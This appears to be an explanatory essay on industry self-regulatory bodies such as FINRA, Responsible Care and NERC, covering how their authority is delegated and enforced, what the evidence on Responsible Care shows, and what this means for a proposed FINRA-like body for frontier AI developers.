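# Industry self-regulatory bodies with official powers: when their authority is real and when it is only on paper

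## What self-regulatory bodies are and how to tell whether their powers are real

An industry self-regulatory body sets or applies rules for the firms in an industry, and those same firms run it or pay for it. Examples include stock exchanges, advertising-complaints panels and the council that oversees the reliability of the North American power grid. Many of these bodies also do official work. A government may have one write technical standards, settle customers' complaints or discipline firms that misbehave. The task or power the government hands over is called delegated authority.

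The best-known American case is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates more than 3,000 broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves) and is funded by industry fees. It can fine a firm or permanently bar it from the business. Other bodies have strong powers they have never used, or depend almost entirely on their members' goodwill.

The difference now matters for AI. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Google, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had all backed a FINRA-like body for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Thomas, who also advocates the idea, would build the body's government overseer around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests those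 models. It is hard to tell from such a body's charter whether it would change what developers do, but older industries provide a good deal of evidence.

### How a body gets its official role

*Decentring Regulation* (Black, 2001) collects contradictory definitions of "self-regulation". Many government documents use the term only for schemes with little or no government involvement, while a Canadian guide says there is "nothing voluntary about self regulation", because in Canada the term refers to professions with delegated powers. The definition above is deliberately broad and depends only on who runs or funds the body, not on how much legal backing it has. *Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997) divides legal backing into the body's independence from government and the legal force of its rules, which can range from purely voluntary standards to rules that courts will enforce.

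A statute can give a body its official role. Thomas notes that the US Congress has done this for futures trading, grid reliability and horse racing, with compulsory membership, industry funding and a supervisor. The supervisor is a government agency that approves the body's rules, reviews its decisions and can discipline it. It may also hold a reserve power to make a rule or punish a firm if the body does not. In the United States, a supervisor is required because the private nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional rule, allows a private body to exercise government power only under a government agency's control.

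A regulator can also recognise a body or code that an industry has already built. *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study of 23 schemes by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), includes Japan's Fair Competition Codes and a British scheme for approving consumer codes. Some governments go further and make membership a condition of the operating licence, mainly in financial services. The body then controls who may sell or operate, and a firm that loses its membership may also lose its business.

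A self-regulatory body can get its powers privately, through contract. Firms sign an agreement with an association and accept its rules and penalties, as British newspapers do with their press body. The agreement binds only the firms that sign it.

Governments can also prompt self-regulation informally. A minister asks an industry to clean up some practice, or hints at a law, and the industry sets up a scheme. Black calls schemes that respond to a threat of legislation "coerced" self-regulation, and distinguishes them from mandated, sanctioned (meaning that government approves the rules) and voluntary kinds. Her categories match the legal routes only roughly, since an industry may sign a purely private contract under pressure from a minister. The OECD likewise found governments advising and watching behind the scenes in advertising and anti-spam schemes where they had no formal role.

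### Why governments delegate, and what they risk

The usual economic explanation for self-regulation is that it costs less. A legislature that wants to regulate an industry has to pay for information about it, and then for inspection and enforcement. Ogus explains that an industry body can do each of these more cheaply because its people already know the products, firms deal with them more easily than with officials, and less formal rules take less time to amend. The industry also pays the costs.

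FINRA's budget is $1.3 billion, nearly as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Thomas (2026) in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. A wholesale revision often takes a few months.

Firms sometimes have their own reasons to police each other. When customers cannot judge quality before they buy, one bad supplier hurts the others' reputations, so the group gains from a common standard even though each member would gain by cheating. Ogus reports a prediction that such schemes will last where monitoring is cheap, local markets are few and customers move easily between suppliers.

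The main risk is capture, the use of a regulator's powers to serve the firms it regulates, or some of them against others. A lobby normally has to win over an outside agency first, but under self-regulation the industry already writes the rules. Ogus quotes the economist John Kay's remark that "with self-regulation, regulatory capture is there from the outset". The evidence comes mostly from professions that license their own members. After allowing for education and responsibility, researchers found strong signs that lawyers, dentists, dry cleaners and eyeglass suppliers earned more than they would have under competition. The results were less clear for architects and several medical professions, and one general study found a significant link between licensing and earnings in about half of the systems it examined.

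So capture is common but not certain. But the professions in those studies controlled entry to their markets, and that control also makes firms obey. A government that makes a body strong enough to discipline an industry therefore also gives the industry a reason to capture it.

A government may also tolerate a self-regulatory body that does very little. Ogus points out that governments can take credit for a self-regulatory scheme while its costs appear in no public account. Black adds that people often read reliance on self-regulation as a sign that the government is not serious, and that official guides in Australia and Britain advised against self-regulation for particularly risky activities.

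### Formal power and real authority

A body's formal power is whatever its statute, contract or charter allows it to do. Its real authority is its ability to change what firms do, however often it uses its formal powers. The terms go back to Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which is about hierarchies such as a board and its managers. It defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. The two diverge because people in the hierarchy have different information.

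Their model has a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate), who must choose among projects that all look alike until somebody studies them. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, the agent with probability *e*, and for each of them a higher chance costs more effort. The principal has the right to decide. If she is informed, she picks her favourite project, worth *B* to her. If only the agent is informed, she accepts his proposal, because a blind choice of her own might turn out far worse. His favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. If neither of them knows anything, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is then

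*E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α·*B* − *g*(*E*)

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her own effort. The middle term covers the cases in which the agent really decides. To put some invented numbers on it, suppose the principal is informed 10% of the time and the agent 90%. She makes her own choice in 10% of cases. He gets his in 81% (0.9 × 0.9), and in the other 9% nobody acts. On paper, every one of those decisions is hers.

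Aghion and Tirole's model of principals and agents can be applied to industry regulation, though they did not write about it, by treating the supervisor as the principal and the self-regulatory body as the agent. The SEC may add to FINRA's rules, delete from them or abrogate them. According to Thomas, it rarely edits them, and its commissioners struggle to keep up with rule changes from the many bodies they oversee. In the model, such overload shifts real authority to the agent, as do urgent deadlines and the division of oversight among several superiors. This benefits the principal in one way, because an agent who expects his proposals to stand will work harder on them. But if their interests diverge enough, the agent may keep what he learns to himself, for fear of what an informed principal would do with it.

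A body's formal powers over its firms can also differ from its actual influence over them. It may have the power to fine its members but know too little about them to use it. A body with no statutory power may still get firms to do what it wants because they depend on its good opinion.

### The five steps of an enforced rule

Enforcing a rule takes five things. There has to be a rule clear enough for a firm to break, and it has to bind the firm in question. Somebody has to find the breach, and somebody has to decide the case. Finally, the firm has to face a sanction, meaning a penalty such as a fine, a published finding, suspension or expulsion.

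Any of these can fail while the others work. The OECD warns that firms may weaken a rule until all of them can accept it, or stay outside the scheme and still benefit from the absence of government regulation. FINRA had ample power to expel Bernie Madoff, but that didn't help while his fraud went undetected among thousands of other broker-dealers.

In *Strengthening the Weakest Links*, Akella and Cannon (2004) studied the enforcement of environmental law in Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia and the Philippines. They found grave shortcomings throughout the chain from detection through arrest and prosecution to conviction. If wardens catch more poachers but the courts still convict few of them, poaching stays about as attractive as before. ScienceBlog reported of the study that even high fines could deter almost nobody because so few offenders ever paid one. An industry body auditing its members is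 very different from a public agency pursuing poachers, but the deterrent effect of its penalties also depends on every step from detection to punishment.

Suppose a binding rule carries a fine of $1 million. The body finds 10% of breaches, rules against the firm in half of those cases, and enforces the fine in 80% of its rulings. A firm that breaks the rule has a 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4%, chance of paying, so a breach costs it $40,000 on average. Ruling against the firm in every case it finds would double that figure, while finding every breach would multiply it by ten. The overall chance of a sanction can never be higher than the chance at the weakest step.

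The body can leave some steps to others, but someone has to perform them. For example, a licensing authority can revoke the licence of a firm that breaks a scheme's rules, and a court can enforce a contract.

### What an unused power means

The number of sanctions a self-regulatory body has imposed does not reliably show whether its powers are real. Firms that expect to be punished for breaking the rules seldom break them, so a very strong body and a useless one can both have imposed none.

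When the US Congress rarely holds hearings on an agency, its control over that agency may be either weak or strong. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (Weingast and Moran, 1982) examines this problem in the case of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and competition agency. Critics took the rarity of hearings as proof that agencies like the FTC did as they pleased. Weingast and Moran replied that Congress also works through budgets and appointments, and that the more effective its "club behind the door" is, the less often Congress needs to use it.

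They therefore compared the FTC's mix of cases in 1964–76 with the voting records of the senators who oversaw it. The more the senators favoured consumer activism, the larger the share of cases the FTC brought under a new consumer-lending law. Nearly the whole subcommittee changed after the 1976 election. Its average score on a liberal voting index fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, and Congress turned against the agency, holding hearings and curbing its powers. This is a correlation at one agency, and a change in the public mood could have moved both senators and officials. Even so, it remains true that silence alone does not show whether an overseer is in control.

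Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* describes the same puzzle among business regulators. A classification of 96 Australian agencies by their enforcement habits produced a cluster he calls Benign Big Guns. The Reserve Bank could take over banks and the Broadcasting Tribunal could close a station, yet the core agencies in the cluster hardly ever used such powers. Braithwaite suspected that gentle persuasion worked because the agencies had these powers, but he conceded that the data could not show whether they achieved their goals.

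Braithwaite also saw that a severe sanction can be useless if it is the only one a regulator has. If a regulator's one effective power is to take a television station off the air, using it will be politically impossible for all but the most extraordinary offences, and the station knows this. His remedy is a ladder of sanctions that rises from persuasion through warning letters and civil penalties to loss of the licence. On this reasoning, a body that can only expel its members deserves more suspicion than one that can also impose lesser sanctions.

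A better test than counting punishments is what the body does after serious, publicly known breaches. A body may punish few firms because its powers deter them from breaking the rules, but deterrence cannot explain inaction after a firm has plainly broken an important rule. Since the breach is already known, the body only has to decide the case and impose a sanction.

To illustrate with more invented numbers, suppose a body with real authority acts after 80% of serious public breaches, and a body with nominal power acts after 5%. Ten years with no known breach would produce no sanctions from either, so they don't help distinguish the two. If a serious public breach does occur, the chance that the body takes no action is 20% if its authority is real and 95% if it is nominal. Seeing no action therefore multiplies the odds that its power is nominal by nearly five. A second such case, if independent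 of the first, brings the combined factor to more than twenty.

The breach has to be serious because a sensible regulator handles small ones with an informal warning. The consequence need not be a fine, and it may come from someone else, such as an insurer who acts on the body's findings. But it has to result from something the body did, so a loss of customers over newspaper coverage alone does not count. If no serious breach has come to light, the test cannot be applied. The next best evidence, similar to Weingast and Moran's, is whether firms change their conduct when the body changes its demands.

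### Six bodies, step by step

Official backing for self-regulatory bodies varies widely between industries. FINRA and the grid body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, are backed by a statute and a federal supervisor. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US reactor operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, has neither. Responsible Care is the chemical industry's safety and environmental programme. The Independent Press Standards Organisation handles complaints against most large British newspapers. The Frontier Model Forum coordinates risk management among AI companies. In April 2026 its members included every major frontier developer except xAI, and Thomas noted that it lacked statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

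| Body | Writes the rule | Binds the firm | Finds breaches | Decides cases | Imposes a sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Yes, with SEC approval | Yes, by law | Yes, by examination | Yes, with appeal to the SEC and the courts | Fines, suspension, permanent bar |
| Grid reliability body | Yes, with federal approval | Yes, by law | Yes, with regional bodies | Yes, under federal review | Fines, under federal review |
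| Nuclear operators' institute | Yes | Members only | Yes, by plant inspection | Yes, it rates plants | No fines; pressure from peers and insurers |
| Responsible Care | Yes, through the trade association | Members only | Partly, through outside auditors | The trade association | Expulsion at most |
| UK press body | An industry committee does | Only publishers under contract | Mostly through complaints | Yes | Published corrections; fines under the contract |
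| Frontier Model Forum | Guidance only | No | No | No | No |

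## Why firms break rules that nobody enforces

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme could at most expel a member that ignored its rules, and in its first decade it expelled nobody. Many economists would expect members of such a programme to follow the rules only when it suited them. Other scholars think that embarrassment, shared values and good advice can replace punishment. Since 1987 American chemical plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers can check both predictions against those reports.

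### A reputation that firms share

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share prices of other chemical companies fell along with Union Carbide's. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, explains that outsiders seldom know which plants are careful. Campaigners may target a company because it is large and visible, and legislators may regulate every firm because of the failures of a few. If outsiders could tell the firms apart, a careful company would get credit for its own efforts and have much less need of an industry programme.

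Firms in an industry share a reputation, and they all benefit from it whether or not they help to protect it. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave that work to the others, which economists call free riding.

In a hypothetical industry of ten firms, complying with the industry's code costs a firm 40. Each firm that complies improves the industry's standing by an amount worth 100. All ten firms share that benefit equally, so each gets 10 whether or not it complies.

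| Other firms that comply | Net gain to a firm that complies | Net gain to a firm that does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | −30 | 0 |
| Five | 20 | 50 |
| All nine | 60 | 90 |

If all ten firms comply, each nets 60. If only one breaks the code, it nets 90, because it still collects 10 from each of the other nine and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, a firm gains 30 by breaking the code, because it saves the 40 that compliance costs and loses only the 10 it would have received from its own compliance. Every firm has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, each nets zero.

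A sanction changes a firm's decision only if its expected cost is more than 30. If the body catches one violator in four, the sanction has to exceed 120, which is three times the cost of complying. If the body also punishes only half of the violators it catches, the sanction has to exceed 240.

Expulsion may be a weak sanction here, since an expelled firm still collects its 10 from every firm that complies. It loses only the services that the association reserves for members. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), lists training, market information and group discounts among these, and notes that firms can get many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without joining. If one violator in four is caught, the threat of losing the members-only services would deter a firm from violating the rules only if those services were worth more than 120 to it.

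Real industries have both large and small firms, which can help sustain compliance. Suppose one firm is so big that it receives 50 of every 100 in benefits. It will comply even if nobody else does, because its benefit of 50 exceeds the cost of 40. The other firms can then free-ride on its efforts. Lenox thinks companies such as Dow and DuPont kept Responsible Care going for roughly this reason.

Fear of something worse, such as a costly law, can also keep some firms complying. Suppose an industry has ten firms, complying costs each firm 30, and the government will pass a law costing every firm 50 unless at least seven comply. If exactly seven comply, none of them will want to stop, because stopping would save the firm 30 but bring in the law, which would cost it 50. The other three avoid the law without complying. But if no firm is complying yet, none can prevent the law on its own, so the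 scheme may never start.

Some groups have controlled cheating without a government because they could punish cheats themselves. Lenox mentions New England lobstermen who cut the buoys from the traps of anyone who overfished, and eleventh-century Maghribi traders who ostracised merchants for breaking their commercial code. A modern trade association can't destroy a member's property, antitrust law discourages it from imposing fines, and a firm that dislikes its penalties can resign.

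### Joining for cover

Some firms that join a scheme may do it more harm than the free riders that stay outside. After an accident, a company can point to its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice, so the protection is worth most to the companies most likely to have one.

As an invented example, suppose a clean firm expects to lose 20 a year to lawsuits and a dirty firm expects to lose 200. Membership halves these losses because courts and campaigners take it as a sign of good faith, so membership is worth 10 to the clean firm and 100 to the dirty one. If dues and paperwork cost 30, only the dirty firm joins, which economists call adverse selection.

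Membership may also make a firm less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose the dirty firm could spend 60 on equipment that would halve its expected losses. Outside the scheme, the firm would buy the equipment because it would save 100. Inside, membership has already cut the expected losses to 100, so the equipment would save only 50. The firm doesn't buy it, and adopts the code only on paper.

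Both problems depend on outsiders being unable to see what members do. A scheme could avoid them by checking applicants, inspecting members and removing those that fail. Responsible Care did very little of this in its early years.

### What Responsible Care asked of its members

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, set up Responsible Care in October 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the main early study of the programme, reports that favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% in the preceding decade. The association made participation a condition of membership. It wrote ten guiding principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning with neighbours.

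The codes specified what firms had to set up but set no targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. A company could comply by redesigning its production process but, as King and Lenox point out, it could also comply by using less paper in its offices.

Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent in the result, signed by its chief executive. The association did not require outside verification. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently operated in ways inconsistent with the programme, but it expelled none in the period King and Lenox studied.

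### Whether members cleaned up faster

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, the federal database of plants' emissions, to follow 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. About 1,500 firms owned these plants, and only 130 of the firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. But the participants were large and owned about a third of the plants.

To compare very different plants, King and Lenox first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry and each year. A plant's score was the difference between its actual emissions and this estimate, and a firm's score was the average of its plants'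 scores, weighted by plant size.

Members tended to be bigger, more concentrated in chemicals and better known to the business students whom King and Lenox surveyed. This fits the free-riding model, because such firms have the most to lose from a bad collective reputation. But members also polluted more than comparable firms in their own branch and operated in dirtier branches, as adverse selection would predict. There was no sign after 1990 that dirty firms were rushing to join or clean ones were leaving.

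The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but in the main comparison, Responsible Care's members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also ran a stricter test, based on how firms changed after joining or leaving, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left, however, so this test relied on little data. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before while members improved at the same rate, possibly because the programme turned critics' attention towards the firms outside it.

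These models explained very little of the variation in firms' progress. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The programme may therefore not have slowed its members' progress, but there is no sign that it helped.

The emissions data also suggest that fear of expulsion does not explain why no members were expelled. If that fear had kept members in line, they should have improved faster than non-members, but they did not.

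Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, considered the earlier results hard to interpret because firms choose whether to join. A useful programme will look useless if the firms that join are the ones that struggle most to cut pollution, and a useless one will look effective if its members were going to clean up anyway.

To get round this, they looked for things that make a company more likely to join the programme but do not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. For companies with several plants, they predicted membership from the circumstances of the other plants. If Dow faced political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, for example, the whole company might join, including a plant in Louisiana, but the pressure would not itself make the Louisiana plant any cleaner. For companies with a single plant, they used other predictors, such as whether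 the company had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed.

They applied this correction to 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. Before the correction, members' plants had roughly 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than similar plants outside the programme. The correction reduced the gap to about 5%, which suggests that most of it came from the kind of firm that joined. The remaining effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a likely range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. For comparison, the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 6% a year. Their final estimates, from a larger set of 3,278 plants, put the increase in members' pollution at 15.9%.

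Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also estimated what would have happened if all 884 plants outside the programme in 1999 had joined. They were confident that pollution per employee would have risen at 377 of the plants and fallen at only 17. The method assumes that companies do not spread cleaner technology from one plant to another, and it would miss any benefit that reached non-members. Still, researchers using two different designs have now failed to find the improvement that the programme promised.

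Responsible Care may nevertheless have given the industry much of what it wanted. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical firm hurt other firms more after a major crisis, and less once the industry had formed the programme. King later reported, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that the programme had raised chemical firms' share prices by calming public fears. A trade association can restore an industry's reputation by changing what people believe, whether or not the plants get cleaner.

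### Programmes that expel members

If weak sanctions are the problem, programmes that expel members should attract different firms from those that don't. Lenox and Nash compared four trade-association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Cleaner firms were more likely to join one programme, but more polluting firms were more likely to join at least one other. The programmes that avoided this adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, and the less successful ones did not.

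This comparison offers some support for expulsion, but it covers only four programmes, and they may have differed in other ways that mattered. Lenox himself calls the explanation speculative. The comparison is also only about which firms join, so it cannot show whether the threat of expulsion made any of them cleaner.

The National Association of Chemical Distributors expelled firms that refused to be checked. It suspended several for missing a 1992 deadline to assess themselves, and they later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it ended the membership of three firms that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier. It removed nine more for refusing on-site audits, which it had made compulsory in 1998. Nash records no expulsion for bad results, and firms with deficient systems got a year to fix them.

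The distributors' association could be this strict because its members' suppliers cared whether distributors met the standards. Responsible Care required the big manufacturers to check their distributors, and a manufacturer could drop a distributor that fell short. Distributors had grown tired of a different audit from every supplier and wanted a single audit that all suppliers would accept. Membership had therefore become valuable to each firm individually. In the ten-firm industry, the equivalent would be members-only benefits large enough to make expulsion a serious loss.

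### The case for peer pressure

The ten-firm example leaves out much of what happens in an industry association, because its firms never meet, learn nothing from one another and care only about money. Defenders of voluntary programmes argue that real executives respond to much besides money, and that formal penalties are often unnecessary.

Embarrassment can also be a sanction. The chemical association held thousands of meetings a year, at which a chief executive whose company lagged might have to face peers who had done the work. In 1996 its board decided to give the names of lagging firms to a committee, and board members and staff then urged those firms to do more. In June 2000 the board voted to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and to circulate the list among them. Nash writes that some firms reportedly resigned under this pressure, although the association maintained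 that it had expelled nobody. If an executive would pay more than 30 to avoid embarrassment that is sure to happen, the prospect of it deters as well as a fine.

Managers may also come to believe in the code. Nash recounts a 1995 interview study of 16 mid-sized chemical firms, in which some managers described Responsible Care as a "whole new way of thinking". Other firms had done little more than write down what they were already doing. Yet all 16 had begun to audit the safety of their carriers and to demand more of their distributors. Neither change would show up in toxic emissions data.

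Sharing know-how can also lead firms to comply. Suppose the leading firms teach the others a technique that cuts the cost of complying from 40 to 8. Every firm would then comply without any threat of punishment, because it gains 10 from its own compliance. An association that holds workshops and circulates good practice might achieve this for some of its rules, particularly those that save firms money.

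The emissions studies show that none of this made members cut pollution faster than other firms, but there is better evidence for informal pressure in another part of the programme. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran examined 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members' plants had more of these accidents, with 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12 at other plants. But after adjusting for the tendency of more hazardous firms to join, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

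The size of this effect is very uncertain. The estimate was significant only at the 10% level, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents. A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The main model implies that, without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds a year per 100 plants, but 6.70 accidents related to process safety or the programme's codes. This is impossible, because the second category is part of the first. The figures therefore deserve little trust as measurements, although both methods pointed to fewer accidents.

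Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the same programme might reduce accidents but not pollution because safety is comparatively cheap and pays for itself. A chief executive who has to sign a safety report and discuss it with peers will give safety more attention. Workers have their own reasons to follow safe procedures, and fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs. Cutting toxic emissions often requires new equipment, and many of the emissions were legal, so a firm might get little back for the expense. In the ten-firm example, a reminder may be enough when complying costs 8, but it will have little effect when it costs 40.

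Even the safety benefit may not have lasted. In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) fitted a similar model to the years 1995–2010 and found no significant reduction in members' accidents. They suggest that the gains may have come early, when memories of Bhopal were fresh, or that other firms had since caught up.

### After outside certification

King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", such as the federal regulator behind the nuclear operators' institute. The chemical association first tried to improve its checks by sending teams led by industry peers to review members' management systems. These reviews did not look for breaches of the law or make members very open. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, had called 192 participating facilities with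 nine questions about policies that the programme required them to publish. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only 25% of facilities were willing and able to share the information.

In 2002 the association went further, announcing that from 2005 every member would have to be certified by an independent auditor and renew the certification every three years. The auditor would visit the firm's headquarters and a sample of its plants. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, reported that the association would also post each firm's performance data on its website. King said in an account for the Tuck School of Business that the industry had responded to his and Lenox's findings by adding verification and a system for disciplining firms that did not comply.

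The programme was also overhauled because members could meet most of its demands merely by obeying the law, and some companies had begun to distance themselves from it. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, report that laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

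Certification should have reduced moral hazard, because a firm could no longer grade itself. To test this, researchers compared the change in members' performance after 2005 with the change at chemical plants outside the programme over the same years. This comparison would remove any improvement in cleanliness or safety that was common to the whole industry.

The 2013 draft reported a fall in members' emissions, but the final analysis, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. It used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant change in either the probability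 or the severity of accidents.

King was more hopeful about the reformed programme. In his Tuck School of Business article, he cited research suggesting that participants had become more likely to have management systems that were reducing toxic waste. But that research came out in 2005, the year certification became compulsory, so it could not have measured the effect of certification.

Outside audits could still be useful despite these null results. A modest benefit could be hard to detect, and the growth of regulation may have left less for certification to add. The results may also reflect what the auditors checked, which Vidovic and colleagues describe as whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress towards them. The certified standard did not set a level of emissions, so a plant could pass the audit without meeting any particular limit.

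## Setting standards: how rules written by an industry come to bind it

Responsible Care's codes applied only to members of the chemical industry's trade association, and a company that disliked them could leave. Engineers from the American power industry still draft most of the rules for keeping the grid stable, but since 2007 any company that owns or runs part of the high-voltage system has had to obey them or risk a fine.

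The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) manages the writing of these rules, which it calls reliability standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises NERC.

### From a draft to a legal duty

A NERC standard begins as a written request. A committee of industry representatives decides whether to take it up, and a drafting team, mostly engineers from power companies, writes a draft and posts it for comment. Companies, large customers and others who have registered to vote then approve or reject the draft. If it passes, NERC's trustees, who must be independent of the power companies, adopt it and send it to FERC. Companies have to obey the standard only once FERC has approved it and its start date has arrived.

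Voters belong to ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators and large customers. Under NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023), each segment has equal weight, so the largest group can't outvote the rest by numbers alone. A draft needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass, and at least 75% of the registered voters must return a ballot.

In an example from NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024), 346 voters support a draft and 116 oppose it, so 75% are in favour. To get the weighted vote, NERC works out the share in favour within each segment and averages the eight segments in which anyone voted yes or no:

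(0.833 + 0.800 + 0.632 + 0.714 + 0.412 + 0.600 + 0.800 + 0.700) ÷ 8 = 0.686

The draft passes, but only just. The fifth segment's 17 votes, 10 of them against, counted for as much as the first segment's 240.

Getting a draft through this process can take years. In November 2020, after several large and sudden losses of solar power, NERC published a report with recommendations for the industry. Operators did not have to report most such losses, because the reporting thresholds suited conventional power stations. According to NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), the standards committee started a project in May 2023, and the first draft won only 32% of the vote that September. When a revised version reached the trustees in June 2026, it still needed FERC's approval, and reporting had remained voluntary for more than five years after the 2020 report.

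### Other routes to a binding standard

A government can write an industry standard into its own regulations. American nuclear regulations, for example, incorporate parts of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler and pressure-vessel code, so a reactor operator that departs from those parts breaks federal rules. Regulations normally incorporate a particular edition, so a newer one has no legal force until the government adopts it.

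A government can also buy only from firms that meet a standard. This puts pressure only on firms that want its business, but it may not require a new law. Thomas suggests that the US executive branch could use procurement this way for AI standards before Congress acts.

Private contracts can also make an industry's rules binding. Shops that accept payment cards follow the card industry's data-security standard because their contracts require it. NERC's standards apply in the Canadian province of Nova Scotia partly by agreement. In a 2010 memorandum, the utility Nova Scotia Power agreed to comply with the standards that its provincial regulator approves and to accept NERC's monitoring system. In April 2026, NERC's trustees approved an amendment that adds the province's new grid operator.

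In much of European product law, legislators set general requirements, such as adequate safety, and ask standards organisations to work out the technical details. A firm that follows the resulting standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. It may prove compliance some other way, but that is usually harder and riskier, so a voluntary standard can become the normal way to obey the law.

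### How the grid's voluntary standards became law

Utilities founded NERC in 1968, three years after a major blackout in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. For almost four decades its standards were voluntary, and nobody could punish a company for ignoring them. On 14 August 2003, another blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators from both countries found that companies had broken several of NERC's standards beforehand, and recommended that governments make the standards mandatory.

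Congress responded with the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added a section on reliability to the Federal Power Act. Under that section (*Title 16—Conservation § 824o* of the U.S. Code), FERC certifies one organisation to develop and enforce standards. All users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system, which excludes local distribution, must comply, even if they had no part in writing the rules.

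FERC chose NERC in 2006, and NERC submitted 107 standards. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007) approved 83 of them but directed NERC to make significant improvements to 56 of those, in a passage that Quebec's energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie (2016), later reproduced. FERC had decided to start enforcing imperfect standards while NERC improved them.

NERC can now fine a company for breaking a standard, after giving it notice and a chance to be heard. NERC then files the case with FERC, and the fine can take effect on the 31st day after the filing. FERC may confirm, change or cancel the fine. It can also order a company to comply, or penalise it directly, without waiting for NERC.

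### What FERC can and cannot do with a standard

FERC may approve a standard if it finds it "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". It must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, but it may not defer to NERC on how a standard would affect competition. This distinction is sensible because power companies know more about transformers than officials do but have an interest in rules that burden their rivals.

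If FERC disapproves of any part of a standard, it must send the standard back to NERC. It can also order NERC to submit a standard that "addresses a specific matter". It cannot write the standard itself, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission can rewrite the rules of the bodies it supervises. FERC and NERC also cannot use this part of the law to make anyone build new power plants or transmission lines.

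Under the U.S. Code, FERC may take any "necessary or appropriate" action against NERC to ensure that it complies with an order, so NERC could not safely refuse to answer one. Thomas's argument that FERC cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response therefore seems a little too strong. But if NERC meets the deadline with a weak standard, FERC must either approve it or send it back to the people who wrote it. In the meantime, companies have to obey only the old standard, if there is one.

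FERC can sometimes change the timetable. Under NERC's plan, its third winter standard would have taken effect at least three months after approval. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025), issued on 18 September, moved the start to 1 October so that the standard would apply that winter. FERC reasoned that companies had known about most of the changes for over a year.

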